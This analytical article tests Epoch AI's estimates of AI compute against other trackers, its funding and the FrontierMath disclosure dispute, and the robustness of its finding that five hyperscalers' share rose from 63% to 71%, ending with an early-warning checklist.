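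A good way to test whether two estimates are independent is to ask whether changing one input would change both. Estimates from OpenAI's power capacity and its cloud bill pass this test fairly well, and Cambricon is another example. The company said in its annual report that one customer provided 79.1% of its 2024 revenue. According to separate press reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, 80% of Epoch AI's count for that year. But Cambricon didn't name the customer, and ByteDance is only the usual guess.

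### Trackers run by others

The TOP500 list, the oldest public tracker of large computers, comes out every June and November. Operators submit their results on a standard benchmark, so the list gives measured speeds rather than the datasheet ratings Epoch AI uses. But the benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic, and its results can't be converted into H100e.

Operators also choose whether to submit. According to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), China stopped submitting systems in 2023 after years of US export controls, and most of the big cloud companies don't submit theirs either. China returned in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that entered in first place. It has no advanced AI chips and came fourth on a benchmark closer to AI work. One expert told Reuters that LineShine wouldn't be in the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their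 systems.

LineShine was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) reported no other large new system from China and only 27 new systems in all, a record low. The number of Chinese systems on the list fell from 30 in June (Institute of Physics Belgrade, *TOP500 June 2026*, 2026) to 18 in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026), while the United States went from 162 to 163. The 27 new systems replaced 27 old ones, at least 12 of them Chinese. Old Chinese machines are probably leaving the list while new ones go unreported, since Huawei alone was selling hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2026. The list is a good way to check figures for a government machine such as El Capitan, but it is almost useless for checking a country's AI compute.

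The AI Index is a compilation, and twenty charts in the research chapter of its 2026 edition credit Epoch AI, including those on notable models, training compute, chip speeds and the world's compute. Its estimate of 29.6 GW for the world's AI data centers is the rated power of the chips in Epoch AI's sales data multiplied by about 2.5, so it has the same gaps as the 17.1 million H100e. The Index takes its data center counts, 5,427 in the United States and 449 in China, from a separate source, Cloudscene. Stanford HAI cautions that these counts don't account for size or computing capacity, so they can't confirm anyone's estimate of compute.

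SemiAnalysis and Omdia do original research, but most of it is for paying clients. Subscribers could compare the two firms' full models with Epoch AI's, but everyone else sees only the figures that reach the press, and Epoch AI has often already used those. Omdia's total for Nvidia's 2024 sales is well below Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covers only part of the year. Dividing an Omdia count for one customer by an Epoch AI total would therefore understate that customer's share. IDC is useful mainly for its total for China.

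Individual researchers publish their estimates for free and usually explain their reasoning, but they often start from the same inputs. One writer's count, posted in late 2024, used Meta's own forecast of 600,000 H100e as the figure for Meta, so its close match with Epoch AI's later estimate isn't new evidence. The writer then scaled Meta's figure by estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue to get 750,000 to 900,000 for Microsoft, so an error in Meta's forecast would make both figures wrong. An Epoch AI researcher had commented on a draft, and the writer acknowledged that the two probably used much of the same evidence.

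AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the next few years of AI, provides a better check on the world total. It starts from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain rather than from revenue. It forecasts a tenfold rise from March 2025 to 100 million H100e in December 2027, which implies about 10 million at the start. Its stated growth rate of 2.25-fold a year implies about 10.8 million. Epoch AI's figure for the end of March 2025, as reproduced in the AI Index, is 9.6 million.

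The two figures are 4–12% apart, and part of that gap could be the smaller chip designers that Epoch AI leaves out. This is good support for the rough size of the total but weaker support for the exact figure, since the 9.6 million comes from the version of the database that overcounted Trainium2 chips.

| Tracker | Method | Access | Value as a check on Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 | Operators submit benchmark results | Free | Good for public supercomputers, poor for companies and China |
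| SemiAnalysis | Research on supply chains and sites | Mostly paid | Potentially the best, but Epoch AI already uses the public part |
| Omdia | Estimates of shipments by customer | Mostly paid | Limited, since Epoch AI's customer shares rely on it |
| IDC | Market estimates | Mostly paid | Rough check on China |
| Stanford HAI | Compiles other people's data | Free | Almost none for compute |
| AI 2027 | Supply chain model | Free | Good for the world total in March 2025 |

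### Who pays Epoch AI

Epoch AI is funded mainly by donations. Its website lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those with a stated amount total about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $48 million of that, including $22.7 million in October 2026. It also gave $2.7 million in March 2026 for the data center tracker.

Epoch AI has done paid work, mostly testing models or building benchmarks, for four companies in the databases: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and, on a small scale, Anthropic. Other clients include the hedge fund Bridgewater, the British government and the AI Index, which is one more reason not to treat the Index as an outside check. Epoch AI doesn't publish the amounts and may leave out engagements under $30,000, so an outsider can't tell how much of its income comes from AI companies. It also holds semiconductor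 and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

Epoch AI's stated policy is to keep full editorial control over anything it publishes, to disclose industry sponsorship and access to data, and not to lobby. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI, but the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model that December. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored under 2%.

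A contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding. The post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argued that contributors should know how companies might use their work before they agree to it. The Decoder reported that most of the mathematicians had believed only Epoch AI would use the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized. He said that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about it.

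Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI was free to test any company's model on them and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly, which explains the public silence. The agreement doesn't explain why the contributing mathematicians weren't told that an AI company was the sponsor, since nothing in it prevented that.

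The two accounts of the holdout set also differ. Besiroglu described it as unseen by OpenAI. In the fuller account, Epoch AI said it was still finalizing the set and that OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions, so the finished set wasn't available to check the o3 score when OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

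The dispute is a reason to look up who paid for a piece of Epoch AI's work, but it is only indirect evidence about the compute databases. Outsiders can rerun the chip estimates from public accounts and published code, whereas they couldn't inspect the FrontierMath problems. The known errors in the chip estimates also go in both directions, since Epoch AI counted too few Blackwells and too many Trainium2 chips. Outsiders can't check the mix of TPU versions this way, though, because Epoch AI doesn't name the experts behind that estimate.

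## Testing whether AI compute has become more concentrated

In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. This is the most direct public evidence on whether AI compute has become more concentrated. The data are free to download, so readers can check how much of the eight-point rise remains under other reasonable ways of counting.

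Epoch AI made a looser version of the claim in its newsletter, writing that the five "now control about two-thirds of the world's compute", up from around 60%. "Control" is a stronger word than the data support, because the owners database credits a cloud company with every chip it rents out. Epoch AI gives no confidence interval for either percentage.

### Where the eight points come from

Both percentages are shares of the stock, not of new sales. Epoch AI's sales table from January 2026 adds up to about 2.5 million H100e through March 2024 and about 20 million through 2025. The five companies' holdings therefore grew from about 1.6 million to 14.2 million H100e. They bought 12.6 million of the 17.5 million sold in between, or 72%.

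If they had bought exactly 72% of new chips in every quarter from early 2024, their share of the stock would still have risen, because they had bought a smaller share in 2022 and 2023 and the stock took time to catch up. It would have reached about 69% by the end of 2024 and 71% a year later. The quarterly file in the owners download would show whether this happened.

The five companies' share of the AI compute stock may be near its peak. Nvidia's remarks imply that they bought about 60% of its data center output in early 2025 but only 53% in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Nvidia supplies roughly 60% of new compute, so that seven-point fall would lower their share of all new compute by about four points, to around 68%. Their share of the stock would then start to fall unless Google's TPUs made up the difference.

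TPUs already explain most of the rise:

| Chips owned by the five | Share of world compute, March 2024 | Share, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | 13.1% | 18.7% |
| Amazon's own chips | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Nvidia and AMD chips (the remainder) | 44.6% | 46.6% |
| Total | 63% | 71% |

The first column uses the January table and the second uses later estimates, so the split is approximate, but more than five of the eight percentage points come from Google's own chips (TPUs). Only about two come from the five companies buying more of the chips Nvidia and AMD sell. The TPU estimate is one of the less certain ones. Using the ends of its 90% interval instead of the median would put the five companies' share at 70% or 72%.

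TPUs will be harder to assign to an owner from 2026 on. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all become TPU customers. Chips that go to Oracle or Meta count toward the five companies' share, but chips that Anthropic owns don't. Anthropic is expected to buy about 1.4 million H100e, out of a world stock of about 40 million, so crediting those chips to Google would overstate the five companies' share by about 3.5 percentage points.

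### Other ways of counting

The following results are rough calculations from Epoch AI's published figures. Each changes one choice and leaves the others alone.

| Choice | Early 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 63% | 71% |
| Add a year of Amazon's older chips | 66% | 71% |
| Use lower Nvidia shares for Microsoft and Meta in 2025 | 63% | 69% |
| Assume that untracked designers grew from nothing to 10% of compute | 63% | 64% |
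| Add CoreWeave and xAI to the five | About 65% | 78% |
| Hyperscalers install chips in one quarter, others in two | 72% | 75% |
| Hyperscalers install chips in two quarters, others in one | 53% | 63% |

Epoch AI starts the comparison in 2024 because it has tracked TPUs only since 2023 and the shares were unstable with less than a year of earlier data. Amazon's chips first appear in the sales table in the first quarter of 2024, at about 48,000 H100e of older models per quarter. If Amazon had installed them at the same rate throughout 2023, the starting share would be nearly 66%. Including the AMD and Huawei chips missing from before 2024 would lower that share.

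Epoch AI adopted 21% as Microsoft's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales and 13% as Meta's, but its own estimates from capital spending are 18% and 11%. Using the lower figures would reduce the final share by about two percentage points. An error in dividing sales among the five companies matters less, because Nvidia's statements about its largest customers limit their combined total.

Epoch AI believes that chips from the designers it doesn't track make up less than 10% of world compute. If they made up a steady 10% and the five companies owned none of them, the five companies' share would have risen from 57% to 64%. Only the extreme case in the table nearly removes the rise, and that case is unlikely because, as Epoch AI notes, Meta and Microsoft are among the untracked designers.

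Including CoreWeave and xAI makes the rise in concentration look much steeper, but they are obvious choices only in hindsight, and any group chosen because its members grew will show growth. Epoch AI's five companies are a fairer test because they were already large at the start.

The choice of how to treat delivery lags matters most. If every owner took equally long to install its chips, the share in operation would trail the share sold by about one percentage point per quarter of delay. Unequal delays have a much larger effect because the stock grows fast. The last two rows assume that the five companies' share in late 2023 was also 63%, and use Epoch AI's totals of 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 and 12 million by June. The share rises in both cases, by 3 to 10 points.

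There is little evidence about which row is more accurate. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it said "within weeks", but there is no comparable figure for the hyperscalers.

Excluding all chips sold before 2024, to allow for retirements, would raise the final share to just under 72%, assuming the five owned 63% of the excluded chips.

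### What the Trainium2 error was worth

Epoch AI published the 71% three weeks after it cut its Trainium2 count by 1.1 million chips, or about 0.74 million H100e, so the figure presumably includes the correction. Putting those chips back shows how much an error of that size matters. Epoch AI credits Amazon with roughly 2.5 million H100e:

Amazon: 2.5 ÷ 20 = 12.5%, but (2.5 + 0.74) ÷ (20 + 0.74) = 15.6%

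All five: 14.2 ÷ 20 = 71%, but (14.2 + 0.74) ÷ (20 + 0.74) = 72%

Amazon's share moves by three points, nearly 40% of the eight-point rise. The combined share moves by only one, because the extra chips raise the world total as well as the five companies' holdings. In general:

Change in share = (1 − share) × chips added ÷ new total

The larger a group's share, the less an error in the count of its own chips can change that share. Claims about one company's share therefore need much better data than claims about the combined share of all five.

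An error of a given size changes the share more at the start of the period, because the total stock was smaller then. The January table lists 84,250 H100e of Trainium2 for the first quarter of 2024. Removing them would lower the starting share from 63% to under 62%. That is a bigger change than the whole correction made to the share at the end of 2025, although it involves about a ninth as much compute.

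### Overlapping intervals and firm rankings

Testing for concentration also means checking which company is ahead. Epoch AI's intervals for Meta's and Google's Nvidia chips overlap, but both figures are shares of the same Nvidia total, so an error in that total doesn't change Meta's proportional lead. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that two such intervals may not overlap when the total is held constant.

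Treating each error as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a rough probability that Meta is ahead. If the errors were independent, the probability would be about 96%, so the overlap is weak evidence of a tie even in that case. If half of the variance comes from the shared total, the probability is over 99%.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to every ranking. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, at 1.74 million H100e to 1.58 million. The uncertainty in OpenAI's figure comes mostly from its power capacity, and the uncertainty in DeepMind's comes mostly from how Google divides its chips. These errors have little in common, so they don't cancel, and there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead.

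The 71% share is also less uncertain than the estimates behind it, because errors that affect both the five companies' compute and the total partly cancel out. If Nvidia's total were 10% higher, the five companies' share would fall by only about half a point.

### Owners and users

The number of companies that own most of the chips is a poor guide to how many decide what to run on them. Concentration seems to be rising faster among users than among owners.

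At the end of 2024, OpenAI had an estimated 386,000 H100e and Anthropic about 209,000. Assuming chips take one quarter to install, about 5 million H100e were running worldwide, so the two companies had about 12%. A year later they had 2.93 million out of 16 million, or 18%. Both shares are less certain than the figures for chip owners, but a six-point rise in one year is large compared with the roughly two points that hyperscalers would have gained in 2025 if their share of new sales had stayed constant.

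The trend has probably continued. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In May, Epoch AI gave an example in which the two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Long before then, their growth would depend on how fast chipmakers could expand production, so the example is better read as a limit on how long the present growth can last than as a forecast.

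The owners database would show none of this, because the two companies rent most of their chips.

### The same chips in other units

Shares also depend on the unit. Up to March 2024, the January table gives Google's TPUs these shares of everything sold:

| Unit | TPUs' share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 33% |
| Rated chip power | 20% |
| H100e | 13% |
| Spending | 8% |

Google had been buying large numbers of small, cheap chips, so concentration in early 2024 would have been much higher if measured by chip count rather than spending. The rise afterwards would probably have been smaller by chip count, as Google moved to larger TPUs.

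H100-equivalents (H100e) are a reasonable compromise, but they leave out memory and the links between chips. The number format can also change how chips rank. Shan and colleagues found that Google's TPUv7 gave up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 when running one large model in 8-bit format. But the TPUv7 has no native 4-bit arithmetic, and SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia still leads in that format.

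### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also compares chips on memory and the links between them. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The index is for "agentic" work, in which a model takes many steps on a long task and must keep track of a long history.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes the results. The index uses the GB300 as its unit, which is Nvidia's B300 chip as sold in racks of 72. One GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for this work but only 2.5 times the H100's rated 8-bit speed. Because of the links between chips, a B300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of the same chip in an eight-chip server.

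Measured results support this. Artificial Analysis replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while responding fast enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of about 41, although the H200 is rated at the same speed as the H100. The ratio per megawatt is about 24. The ratio depends on the test, but all of these are far above 2.5.

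On Epoch AI's sales data, the index grows 4.6-fold in a year, as Li reported, while 8-bit compute grows 2.6-fold. The gain went to buyers of Blackwell racks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that there were 3.4 million Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, making up about 40% of the world's AI compute by rated speed. It assumes for simplicity that all of them are in 72-chip racks.

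This allows a rough test of the 71% share. On the index, a GB300 is worth ten times as much per H100e as an H100. If this holds for all 3.4 million Blackwell chips, and every other chip keeps its H100e value, the five hyperscalers' share falls to about 60%, because neoclouds and other buyers own a large part of the Blackwells. This assumes that the hyperscalers own 57% of them, the middle of the range Nvidia's remarks imply. If every TPU also gained as much as the Blackwells, the share would still be 71%.

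The truth is probably in between, since the newest TPUs are competitive but Google also owns many older, smaller ones. The starting share would need rescoring too, so the index doesn't show whether capacity for running agents has become more concentrated in these five companies. Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and the neoclouds gain under the index, while Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's older TPUs probably lose. China's legally bought Nvidia chips also predate Blackwell.

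The index also has limits, because a chip's capacity depends on how fast each user's answers must arrive. Nexithon Technologies cites a test in which a newer Nvidia rack produced 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 requests at once, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804. Software also affects capacity. In another test, giving a server extra storage for earlier context raised its output 3.7-fold on the same chips, so an owner can gain a lot of capacity without buying more chips.

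For questions about training, H100e is still the better of the two units, because the index measures only inference.

### A checklist for early warning

The delays in this table are based on when Epoch AI published its 2026 figures.

| Change to watch for | Where it would show | How late |
|---|---|---|
| One company buys far more of Nvidia's output | AI Chip Owners | 3–4 months after the quarter ends |
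| A surge in TPU shipments | AI Chip Sales | About 3 months |
| A record-sized campus | AI Data Centers | Often before it opens |
| More smuggling to China | AI Chip Owners, with the smuggling option switched on | About 4 months after the year ends |
| One developer rents much more compute | AI Chip Users | About 8 months after the year ends |
| A company moves chips from one division to another | Nowhere | Missed |
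| Better software on the same chips | Nowhere | Missed |
| A strong model that its developer keeps internal | Nowhere | Missed |

A change also has to be larger than the likely error to be detectable. The input errors tested above move the five companies' share by one or two percentage points, and that share rose by just over one point a quarter. A rise at that pace would take about two quarters to exceed the likely error. With the publication delay, a reader would learn of it after nine or ten months.

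For faster warning:

- Watch shares of new sales each quarter, because the stock reacts slowly.
- Compare quarters within one download.
- Treat a one-company change of three points or less as unproven until the company confirms it.
- Follow rental contracts in the news. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 was public in May 2026, but the users database still ends in December 2025.

The largest gap in the data is how the division of compute inside a company changes. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind could have had 32% to 67% of Google's 3.42 million running H100e at the end of 2025. Google could have moved 1.2 million H100e to DeepMind, as much compute as Anthropic had in total, without changing any figure in the owners database.
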